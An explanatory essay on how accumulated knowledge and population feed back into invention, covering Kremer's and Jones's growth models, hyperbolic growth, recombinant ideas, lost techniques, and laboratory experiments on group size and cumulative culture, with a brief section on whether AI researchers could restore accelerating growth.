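# How accumulated knowledge speeds up invention: cultural evolution, the industrial revolution and AI

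## What the feedback loop between knowledge and invention is

People make most new techniques out of older ones. Economists and researchers who study cultural evolution have built related theories on this observation. In these theories, when more people hold a larger stock of knowledge and are in closer contact, they may add to it faster, so that invention speeds itself up.

The development of the scientific journal from writing is a short example. Writing let people store information outside their heads, where it could outlast them. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, place such storage next to language among the few irreversible turning points of human culture. Printers then needed texts to print and people who could read them. Johannes Gutenberg is usually credited with the press, but Muthukrishna and Henrich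 (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that he mainly popularised techniques that others already had. Two centuries later Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, was sending scientific news to hundreds of correspondents in separate letters. He was not paid for this work, and the Linda Hall Library describes it as a burden to him. In March 1665 he had a month's worth of news printed and sent everyone the same sheets. According to the University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions*, the early *Philosophical Transactions* consisted of extracts from letters, reviews of new books, and accounts of observations and experiments. Moxham records in *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers* that Denis de Sallo had started the *Journal des Sçavans* in Paris that January, so two people with access to presses and learned correspondence launched periodicals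 within about two months of each other.

### The links of the loop

In general, knowledge raises output, and higher output supports more people. More people, in contact with one another, have more ideas. The ideas that others copy and keep add to the stock of knowledge, so the next round of the cycle starts from a higher level. Any of these steps can fail.

Knowledge raises output by changing what people can get from the same materials. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) borrows an example from the economist Paul Romer: people once used iron oxide only as a pigment, and a hundred years later manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to record video. Economists measure this effect as total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined. Suppose a farmer learns to rotate crops and harvests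 110 sacks of grain with the same land, labour and ploughs that used to produce 100. Total factor productivity on that farm has risen by 10 percent. The measure is a residual, so it also includes anything else that raises output without raising the counted inputs, such as good weather.

For most of history, the extra output went to supporting more people. In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, population growth absorbs the gains in output, so income per person stays near subsistence. A village that digs an irrigation channel harvests more grain. Its people eat better for a while and more of their children survive, until the population has grown enough to bring each person's share back to where it started. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2023), which draws human history as a series of feedback diagrams, classes this as a damping effect, because more people dilute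 the resources per head. But although income falls back, the village keeps its larger population, which the rest of the cycle needs. Incomes near subsistence also make very old economies easier to estimate. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by 400 dollars a year each, a standard figure for subsistence in 1990 prices, and gets a gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) of 1.6 billion dollars.

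More output no longer leads to more people, because birth rates fall as incomes rise, a change called the demographic transition. Lenton and Scheffer report that Britain took nearly a century to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, while China made the same change in eleven years, before its one-child policy. They think education partly replaced population growth in the loop, as parents spent their income on schooling fewer children, and these better-educated children went on to speed up technical progress. If so, the loop continued, partly through education. But schooling can only be extended so far, while a population can in principle keep growing for much longer.

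The simplest assumption about population and invention is that twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, because each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many others there are. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a growth model on this assumption. Contact between people matters too. Muthukrishna and Henrich use the term "collective brain" for a population seen as one network that stores, recombines and improves knowledge. They argue that new ideas come from lucky accidents, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements. For example, Alexander Fleming found penicillin because a stray mould had killed his bacteria. At least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had both read Malthus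 and travelled among archipelagos. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they are arguing by example, since nobody has sorted a random sample of inventions by where they came from. They also acknowledge that there can be too much contact, because when everyone copies the same successful people, variety falls and there is less to combine, but they think real societies are far from that point.

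Existing knowledge supplies the parts for new combinations and also helps people choose which combinations to try. In an experiment with 1,243 participants, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025, *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*) found that people who could not draw on knowledge of what things are like and what they are for did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others.

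An idea adds to that stock only if someone else learns it. Cultural evolution is change over time in the skills, beliefs and tools that people learn from one another, through copying, variation and selection. Bicycle makers, for example, copied one another's designs, altered or swapped parts, and kept building the versions that riders preferred. Culture is cumulative when learned skill builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) gives the smartphone as an example. It compares the process to a ratchet, in which people keep a useful change and build on it, but notes that groups can also lose skills, especially when they become small or isolated. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) found that researchers use several definitions, often ambiguous ones, and concluded that other species may meet the core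 criteria, while only humans so far show the extended ones.

### Why the loop can accelerate

The feedback loop between knowledge and invention accelerates because ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Feedback alone need not cause acceleration. Rabbits make more rabbits, but with enough food their numbers grow at a steady percentage. Two carpenters can't use the same drill bit at once, but both can know how to drill. Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first as bright as it was. Kremer, following Romer and Kenneth Arrow, argues that inventing a technique costs the same whether ten people or ten million use it, so a bigger population gets more out of each invention and also has more potential inventors.

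Roodman illustrates this with small numbers. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. With each stock tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology instead stays at one unit throughout, output grows at a constant rate, doubling each generation from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

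The example optimistically assumes that a given investment always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Whether that is true is one of the main disputes about the loop.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A single equation covers the possibilities:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the quantity that grows, such as world population or gross world product, and g is its growth rate. The constant s sets the pace of growth, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on y. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the equation to a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues.

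If B is zero, size drops out and g is always equal to s. This is exponential growth: a constant percentage rate and a constant doubling time. People often use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", but an economy that doubles every thousand years for ever is growing exponentially. If B is above zero, the percentage rate itself rises with size, and growth is superexponential. In the special case of B = 1 the rate is proportional to size, which is hyperbolic growth. (With a negative B, growth slows as the thing gets bigger.)

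Two economies, one with B = 0 and one with B = 1, might each take 1,000 years to double in size for the first time. With B = 0, the growth rate is constant, so every later doubling also takes 1,000 years. With B = 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate doubles whenever the economy's size does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, falling from 1,000 years to 500 and then 250.

| Size, as a multiple of the start | Years elapsed if B = 0 | Years elapsed if B = 1 |
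|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 1,875 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | about 1,998 |

The doubling times, 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … years, add up to a total that approaches 2,000 years but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2,000 years, and the economy's size is infinite at the end of them. The hyperbolic economy starts out growing at 0.05 percent a year, and for the first thousand years hardly anyone could tell it from the exponential one.

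Every positive B has such an end date, which falls y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years after the start, where y₀ is the starting size. If B is 0.5 and the first doubling again takes 1,000 years, each later doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and the end comes after about 3,400 years. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE is close to this, at 0.55.

No real quantity can follow such a path to its end. After twenty doublings, the hyperbolic economy is a million times its original size, with about 17 hours left, and the next doubling has to happen in roughly eight of them. Nobody can build a factory or train an engineer in that time. Roodman points out that the mathematics treats innovation as infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas people need time to adopt real innovations. Energy and natural resources also limit growth. Von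 Foerster and his colleagues put the date of infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. An equation of this kind may still describe a long stretch of the past well, but it has to fail before its end date, and it doesn't show when.

### Three claims to keep apart

The industrial revolution usually refers to the period from about 1760 to 1840, when manufacturers moved to new processes. Lenton and Scheffer date the sustained rise in the growth of output per person to around 1800 in Great Britain.

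Discussions of accelerating growth tend to run three claims together:

1. The loop exists: more knowledge, and more people in contact, cause faster discovery.
2. The industrial revolution was an acceleration of this loop and not an unrelated event.
3. AI could accelerate the loop again.

The rise of both population and technology is not enough to show that the loop exists, since both might have risen for some other reason. In Robert Solow's model, the standard growth model of the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, so there is no loop. A weaker objection is that the loop exists but has little effect, because the easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more work.

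Someone could accept the feedback loop and still hold that the industrial revolution had separate causes, such as Britain's cheap coal and high wages. The economist Robin Hanson, in work that Roodman summarises, offers a rival reading of the long-run record. He treats history as a series of distinct modes of exponential growth, each faster than the last. Hanson (2000) used much the same population figures as Kremer, so the two disagree mainly about which pattern of growth fits the data.

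The claim about AI is that it could restore the link between more output and more researchers, which the demographic transition broke. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, explains the logic in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to produce, and sustaining exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. If more output also leads to more people, growth can be superexponential. More output no longer raises the population much, but it can pay for more computers. If AI systems could do research, more output would again mean more researchers, and machines take less time to build than people take to grow up. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

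The rates of economic growth discussed for AI are far outside modern experience. Researchers at Open Philanthropy have used "transformative AI" to mean AI that raises the growth of gross world product to 20 or 30 percent a year, and Davidson calls growth above 30 percent explosive. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. At 30 percent a year, it would double in a little over two and a half years.

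This claim depends heavily on whether the loop is real, and much less on whether the industrial revolution was part of it. Machine researchers could speed up discovery even if coal caused Britain's take-off. Faster growth would not necessarily be a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in the course of civilisation, because it might only bring forward what would have happened anyway.

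## Growth models in which knowledge speeds up its own creation

Kremer's 1993 model is the simplest complete mathematical version of the feedback loop between knowledge and invention. Later economists changed some of its assumptions and reached quite different conclusions about whether growth accelerates.

### Kremer's model

Kremer starts from a farming economy whose output depends on technology, people and land:

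Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to population. If α is two thirds, doubling the population raises output by 59 percent, because twice as many people have to work the same fields. Economists call 1−α the land share, since it is the fraction of output landowners would receive as rent in a competitive market. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of the land share, because landlords in sharecropping systems usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land, such as making clothes.

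The amount of land does not change, so T can be set to 1. Dividing output by population then gives income per person:

y = A / p^(1−α)

Better technology raises income per person, and a larger population lowers it.

Kremer then adds the Malthusian assumption, with ȳ as the level of income at which births and deaths balance. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income is always equal to ȳ, and the equation for income gives the population that the economy can support:

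p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3, so a new plough that raises A by 10 percent eventually supports 33 percent more people (1.1³ is about 1.33). The effect is this large because the additional people also work and produce part of their own food.

The last assumption is that the number of inventions is proportional to population and that each one raises technology by a given percentage. If c is the inventiveness of one person, technology grows at the rate

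(dA/dt)/A = c·p

Population is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1−α), so its percentage growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology:

(dp/dt)/p = c·p/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth, with B = 1.

If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. In biologists' models of animals with a limited food supply, growth slows as numbers rise. Because these patterns differ from the one his model predicts, Kremer could test the model against estimates of world population, and he found the predicted pattern over most of history.

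Techniques spread between countries, so the model does not imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use techniques invented by at least as many people.

China and India raise a harder problem, because they had huge populations but produced little research when Kremer wrote. Perhaps poor people have less opportunity to invent, so crowding reduces invention by making everyone poorer. Kremer calculates how strong this effect would have to be to reduce total invention. With a land share of one third, doubling the population without better technology lowers income per person by about 21 percent. Total invention then falls only if each person's chance of inventing something drops by more than half, which requires that chance to rise faster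 than the cube of income. The problem disappears in the model's long run, where population grows in response to better technology, so income stays at ȳ and each person remains as inventive as before.

### How earlier discoveries affect later ones

Kremer's assumption that each invention raises technology by a given percentage is stronger than it looks. It means that an inventor in an advanced economy adds more to technology, in absolute terms, than an equally clever inventor in a primitive one. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses a more general equation, which Kremer also considers:

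dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of people looking for new ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much the output of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.75, they have only 68 percent more, because some of them discover the same things. λ could also be greater than 1. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that larger populations allow closer intellectual contact and more specialisation, and pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities.

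The knowledge exponent, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as the microscope did for biologists. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones harder, for example because people made the easy ones first. If φ is zero, these two effects cancel out, and the same number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to technology each year. In Kremer's simple model, λ and φ are both 1.

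A positive φ does not guarantee steady growth. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

If φ is less than 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the percentage growth rate of the knowledge stock, A, falls as A rises. Researchers may add more each year than the year before, but the stock they add to is also larger. With φ at 0.5, doubling the stock lets the same researchers add 41 percent more a year, but the percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent.

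### The condition for acceleration

In a Malthusian economy, however, the number of researchers does not stay constant. Suppose, as Kremer does, that everyone is a potential inventor. Population is then proportional to A^γ, where γ is 1 divided by the land share. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

(dA/dt)/A is proportional to A^(γλ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises with technology if the exponent is positive, that is, if

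γλ + φ > 1

The term γλ measures how much the extra people contribute to discovery. Growth can therefore accelerate even if φ is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one harder, as long as technology supports enough extra people to compensate.

The growth rate is proportional to p^B, where p is population and B is λ − (1−φ)/γ. Growth is exponential only if γλ + φ = 1, and nothing in the model pushes the exponents towards meeting this condition. Roodman (2026) similarly concludes from his own modelling that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

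The result changes once population stops responding to technology. Suppose that population, and with it the number of researchers, grows at a rate n that is fixed from outside the model. The growth rate of technology can only be constant if L^λ and A^(1−φ) grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of technology = λn/(1−φ)

If φ is less than 1, the economy tends towards this rate. When technology grows faster than this, the growing stock of knowledge lowers the growth rate more than the new researchers raise it. When it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by 2 percent a year. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology declines towards zero, although people keep discovering things.

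So the same research equation can produce accelerating growth before the demographic transition and steady growth after it. Steady growth in modern data is therefore not evidence against earlier acceleration.

Jones's paper shows that the acceleration condition matters in the modern case too. When population grows at a fixed rate, technology improves fast enough to make up for the shrinking amount of land per person only if γλ + φ is greater than 1. Otherwise technology can improve and population can grow for ever without any lasting rise in income per person, and an industrial revolution never takes place.

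### Why the value of φ matters

The table shows the effects of doubling the level of technology when λ = 1 and the land share is one third, so that γ is 3. In a Malthusian economy, this doubling makes the population eight times as large.

| φ | Annual additions to technology by the same number of researchers | Growth rate of technology with the same number of researchers | Growth rate of technology in a Malthusian economy |
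|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | × 8 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 5.7 |
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 | × 4 |
| −2 | × 0.25 | × 0.125 | unchanged |
| −2.1 | × 0.23 | × 0.12 | × 0.93 |

If φ is 0.5, γλ + φ is 3.5 and growth accelerates strongly. One estimate from modern research data implies a φ of about −2.1, which makes the sum 0.9. This falls just short of the condition, so growth slows very gradually.

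This arithmetic helps to explain a finding in Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a review of the evidence on growth before industrialisation. He found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. Kremer chose φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 because these values make population growth proportional to population in the Malthusian past and also give 2 percent growth in technology with 1 percent population growth today. His calculation treats the whole population as potential inventors. Counting only professional researchers could give a much lower φ. If their number grew by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, then with λ = 1 the formula for steady growth would give φ = −1.

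In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman pointed out that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is exactly 1. With φ = 0.5, B is 0.83, so growth is still superexponential. With φ = −2.1, B is about −0.03, so growth would look exponential over any realistic stretch of history.

The negative result also depends on the land share. Kremer shows that if the model includes capital that can adjust, population still responds to technology by a factor of 1 over the land share, and he uses 0.1 as an example of a land share in such an economy. With that land share and λ = 1, growth would accelerate for any φ above −9, and −2.1 is well above that. If the land share is one third but λ is only 0.75, φ has to be above −1.25. Garfinkel's result is best read as showing that the model's prediction is fragile, since a plausible change in λ, φ or the land share can reverse it.

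There is also little reason to assume that φ has been the same throughout history. The model would apply an estimate based on modern laboratories and engineering departments to farmers and smiths. Kremer suggests that φ may have been unusually high around the industrial revolution, if a group of related inventions became possible at about the same time.

### How much of the increase came from knowledge itself

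Jones simulated a fuller version of the model, in which people divide their time between working and raising children, and death rates fall as consumption rises. Inventors receive a fraction of output that is set outside the model. The same fraction of workers looks for new ideas, because people move between inventing and other work until both pay the same wage. Jones set λ at 3/4 and φ at 1/2 and started the simulation in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people.

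When inventors always receive half a percent of output, the model produces thousands of years with hardly any growth in consumption, followed by a sharp rise around the time of the industrial revolution. But it predicts too large a population throughout. Jones therefore calculated what share of output inventors would have to receive in each period for the model to match the population estimates exactly. In some periods the model predicted too many people even if nobody invented anything, so he lowered the economy's productivity instead. Between 1100 and 1400, the time of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, the simulated economy runs at about three quarters of its potential.

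In the simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as they did between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Jones splits this increase into three factors:

| Source of the increase | Underlying change | Effect on new ideas per year |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Population grows almost 490-fold | × 108 |
| Earlier knowledge | The stock of ideas grows about 17.5-fold | × 4 |
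| Greater rewards for inventors | Their share of output rises from about 0.003 percent to 5 percent | × 245 |

Because the factors multiply, logarithms give a fair way to compare them. On that scale, earlier knowledge accounts for about 12 percent of the increase, population for 40 percent and rewards for 47 percent. Knowledge had a small direct effect by making researchers more productive, and an indirect effect because better techniques supported the larger population. Knowledge and population together make up the feedback loop and account for slightly more than half of the increase. The rest, from rewards, comes from a change that the model does not explain.

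Jones got the factor of 245 by fitting the model to population data, not by measuring what inventors earned. He assumed the twentieth-century value of 5 percent. Research and development was about 3 percent of output in advanced countries, but he wanted to include other kinds of invention. He interprets the increase as an improvement in property rights and other institutions, such as patents and prizes, that let inventors profit from their work. The calculation would look much the same if printing, schools or scientific societies had instead made people more inventive.

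The factor of 4 depends on φ. With φ = 1, the same increase in the stock of ideas would have contributed a factor of 17.5, and the model would have needed a correspondingly smaller increase in rewards. Jones argued for a lower value because, with a high φ, the simulation required inventors to receive as much as 5 percent of output around 5000 BC, which he considered implausible given what historians know about property rights. This is reasonable but indirect evidence.

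Jones also used the model to ask whether the industrial revolution was inevitable. If rewards are held at their nineteenth-century level, the simulated take-off still happens, but more than 300 years later. So in this model the loop makes an industrial revolution inevitable, and institutions largely determine its date. The model is not accurate enough to support the 300-year figure with much confidence. It has population growth peaking around 2025, although the actual peak was in the 1960s, and world population levelling off at more than 25 billion.

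### Why more combinations need not mean faster discovery

Jones's small factor for earlier knowledge may seem odd if people make most new techniques by combining old ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so ten times as many ideas give roughly a hundred times as many pairs. If people could try every pair at once, and a fixed fraction of them worked, the number of new ideas would be roughly proportional to the square of the number of existing ideas. In Jones's equation φ would be 2, and growth would accelerate without any increase in population.

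Kremer argues that φ cannot have been above 1 in modern times, because the growth rate would then have risen faster and faster. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 percent to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by another 1.5 percentage points during the twentieth.

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) offers a way to reconcile these observations. In his model, people create new ideas by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous. The limit on growth is the capacity to test combinations and develop them into something usable.

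A workshop that can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year would need less than three weeks to test all 45 pairs of ten ideas, after which a shortage of ideas would hold it back. With 1,000 ideas, it would have enough pairs to test for 500 years. With 2,000 ideas, it would have four times as many pairs, but it would still test only 1,000 a year. If it picks pairs at random and the same fraction succeeds, more knowledge no longer speeds up invention, and φ has fallen to zero.

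To go faster, the workshop then needs more people, better equipment or a better way of choosing which pairs to test. Knowledge can still help with the choice, since a chemist who understands why some compounds are stable does not have to test every combination. The value of φ therefore depends on how much knowledge improves the selection of combinations, not just on how many combinations there are.

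### When knowledge is lost

Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2007), in *Technological Progress and Regress in Pre-industrial Times*, point out that in standard models of innovation, including Weitzman's, the stock of knowledge can stop growing but never shrink. Real societies, however, have lost important techniques. Roman builders used a cement that hardened under water, but Europeans forgot how to make it after the empire fell and only relearned or reinvented it in the early thirteenth century. When Florence announced a competition in 1418 to design its cathedral dome, people considered it the architectural challenge of the century, even though the Pantheon in Rome, with a dome of almost the same width, had stood for nearly thirteen centuries.

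Their explanation is that before printing and widespread literacy, most technical knowledge existed only in the heads of the people who used it. A specialised technique has fixed costs, so it needs enough customers to be worth practising. When a plague or a war reduces the population, some techniques become unprofitable, so craftsmen give them up and apprentices never learn them. When the population starts to recover, people have to rediscover these techniques, and until they do, the land cannot support as many people as before.

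The model by Aiyar and colleagues contains a feedback loop, but growth does not accelerate for ever. A larger population makes more specialised techniques profitable, and these techniques support a larger population, until the economy settles at a size that depends on the amount and quality of its land. They cite Baker (2007), a study of 186 indigenous cultures that found effects in both directions: 10 percent more technology supported 7 percent more people per unit of land, and 10 percent more people went with 5 percent more technology. Taken at face value, these figures imply that an initial 10 percent improvement in technology would lead to a further 3.5 percent, then about 1.2 percent, and would level off at a total of a little over 15 percent.

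This is a counterexample to the idea that mutual reinforcement must lead to acceleration, but it does not refute Kremer's model. Baker compared levels of technology in different cultures, while Kremer's equation concerns how fast technology improves. It is also unclear from Baker's figures whether larger populations had more inventors or simply more customers for existing techniques.

Shocks can set back growth even in models where nobody forgets anything. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, observes that if a change in climate, for example, reduces how many people the land can support in Kremer's model, growth returns to about the rate it had when the population was last that size. A society that suffers such shocks often enough may never become large. Collins and two colleagues built a version in which inherited traits that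 make people more innovative also evolve, and do so faster in larger populations. Populations in this version recover more quickly from each successive shock. But the model doesn't specify these traits, so it shows only that history could have worked this way and gives no evidence that it did.

### From the Malthusian economy to modern growth

The simple version of Kremer's model cannot explain why people became richer, since population always grows fast enough to keep income at ȳ. In the fuller version, population growth has a maximum rate, as it does in reality, so technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up and income per person begins to rise. Kremer also assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that people have fewer children once income is high enough. The feedback loop between population and technology therefore leads to a demographic transition, in which population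 growth slows and the loop weakens.

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, give a different reason for the fall in births. In their model, parents respond to the speed of technical change rather than to their own income. The idea goes back to the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling is of little use. When methods keep changing, the parents' experience loses value and the ability to judge something new becomes more useful. Parents therefore have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

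Technological progress in this model depends on the size of the population and on its education. At first the population is small and progress is so slow that parents do not educate their children. Progress still allows the population to grow, which gradually speeds up progress. Once progress passes a certain speed, education becomes worthwhile. Educated children grow up to improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable for the next generation. The state without education is then no longer stable, and the economy moves to a state with high education and fast growth. A slow, steady increase in population can thus cause a fairly sudden change, without any new outside cause at the time.

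Faster progress has two opposite effects on how many children families have. It makes families richer, so they can afford more children, but it also encourages parents to educate each child better, which makes children more expensive. In the model, the income effect is stronger at first, so population and income per person grow together for a while, and the demographic transition comes later.

Galor and Weil compare this sequence with European data. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820. Population growth was about two thirds as large as output growth in both periods, but only a fifth as large between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from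 about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

The order of events fits the model, but other theories also predict that schooling rises and births fall as countries become richer. The equations mostly specify only the direction of each effect (for example, more education speeds up progress), and they do not predict when the change should happen or how fast growth should become.

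Galor and Weil also assume that the rate of progress does not depend on how much people already know. In Jones's notation, φ is 1, so a population whose size and education stay constant can improve technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If φ is below 1, education would have to keep rising, or the population keep growing, to sustain that rate.

In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2005) uses that term for models that explain Malthusian stagnation, modern growth and the transition between them in a single framework. Earlier models usually dealt with only one of these periods. Collins admired how well Galor's work fits together, but wrote in *Galor's Unified Growth Theory* that he was sceptical of such models because they may try to explain too much.

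### Why population data cannot settle the matter

The models show which conditions lead to acceleration, but it is much harder to find out whether those conditions held, because different models can produce the same population curve. Kremer's data mainly determine the value of B, and many combinations of λ and φ give the same B. For example, λ = 0 and φ = 4 would make population growth proportional to population, just as in his simple model, but invention would then depend only on existing knowledge and not on the number of people.

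The record of modern growth rules out a constant φ of 4. But Kremer concedes that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped below 1. He finds this less plausible than a model in which research requires human activity, because he doubts that inventions became less likely to lead to further inventions just as science became more systematic. He relies on plausibility here because the population series doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

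It is also uncertain how much of early population growth came from invention. Garfinkel thinks that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation before industrialisation, though he bases this on limited reading in the history of agriculture. Farmers also fed more people by clearing forests, acquiring more draft animals and planting crops that had spread from elsewhere. Population growth is therefore an unreliable measure of how many new ideas people had. In the laboratory, by contrast, researchers can change only the size of a group and see whether its members make better tools.

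## Laboratory experiments on how groups accumulate skill

Muthukrishna and Henrich's collective brain hypothesis predicts that larger and better connected groups develop more complex skills even if their members are no cleverer. In *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013), Henrich suggests that Neanderthals may have made simpler tools than modern humans just because they lived in smaller and more scattered groups. Many scientists had assumed that Neanderthals were less intelligent. Archaeologists cannot easily tell which explanation is right, but laboratory researchers can assign people to groups at random, so that the groups differ in size but not, on average, in ability.

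In the hypothesis, innovation depends on how accurately people copy and how much their ideas differ, as well as on group size and contact. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that more accurate copying or more varied ideas can also do harm.

### Henrich's model of copying

Henrich's 2004 model gives a precise reason why population size might matter. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, explain it using basket making as an example. Each of N people tries to copy the best basket maker of the previous generation, whose skill is z. Most end up less skilled than this teacher because they make copying mistakes, but a few end up better through luck, a good guess or an experiment.

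The model assumes that the learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The peak of the curve lies at z − α, so α measures how much skill a typical learner loses. The width of the curve is β, which measures how much learners differ from one another. In a Gumbel distribution, the average lies 0.577β above the peak, and the best of N learners can be expected to lie a further β·ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best learner therefore has an expected skill of z − α + β(0.577 + ln N). This person becomes the next teacher, so the expected change in skill from one generation to the next is

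Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The average skill in the population changes by the same amount, because the average learner is always the same distance below the teacher. Skill stays constant if Δz is zero, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Below this size, even the best learner usually falls short of the teacher, and the skill decays. If α/β is 7, N* is about 616 people. Suppose that the teacher scores 100 points, α is 7 points and β is 1 point. Each learner then has a chance of only about 1 in 1,100 of beating the teacher, but a large population has many learners:

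| Number of learners | Expected score of the best learner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95.9 |
| 100 | 98.2 |
| 616 | 100.0 |
| 10,000 | 102.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 107.4 |

The critical size is very sensitive to how hard the skill is to copy. It falls to about 227 people if α/β is 6 and rises to about 1,670 if α/β is 8.

Population has a much weaker effect here than in Kremer's model, where twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 points to the change per generation. The formula for that change also does not include the current level of skill, so knowing more does not by itself help people improve a technique faster. If better skills support a larger population, later gains do become larger, but the model does not specify how z relates to output, so it does not determine whether the economy's growth rate would rise.

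If α and β were fixed, skill would rise or fall forever. But Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, say the model gives each population a stable level of skill, which is higher in larger populations. This makes sense if more complex techniques are harder to copy, because α then rises as the technique improves, until losses equal gains.

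Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, call this the treadmill model, because a population has to keep making improvements just to replace what it loses in copying. They dispute both its assumptions and its predictions. One questionable assumption is that everyone learns from a single person. A potter can learn about clay from one neighbour and about firing from another. Kempe and Mesoudi point out that a larger population would then help for a different reason, because learners could combine knowledge from more people.

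### Experiments in which larger groups did better

In a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues in Montpellier, players learned to make a fairly simple virtual arrowhead and a complex virtual fishing net. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students took part in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and each played 15 rounds. Players could see how well the others had done and copy one of their designs. Kempe and Mesoudi report that only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead and maintained the quality of the net. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both tools.

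If Henrich's formula applied exactly to the arrowheads, a critical size between 4 and 8 would mean that α/β was between about 2 and 2.7. A skill that 500 people would lose and 700 would keep would have a ratio of about 7, which would make it much harder to pass on. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect, but provides little evidence about whether such a skill exists.

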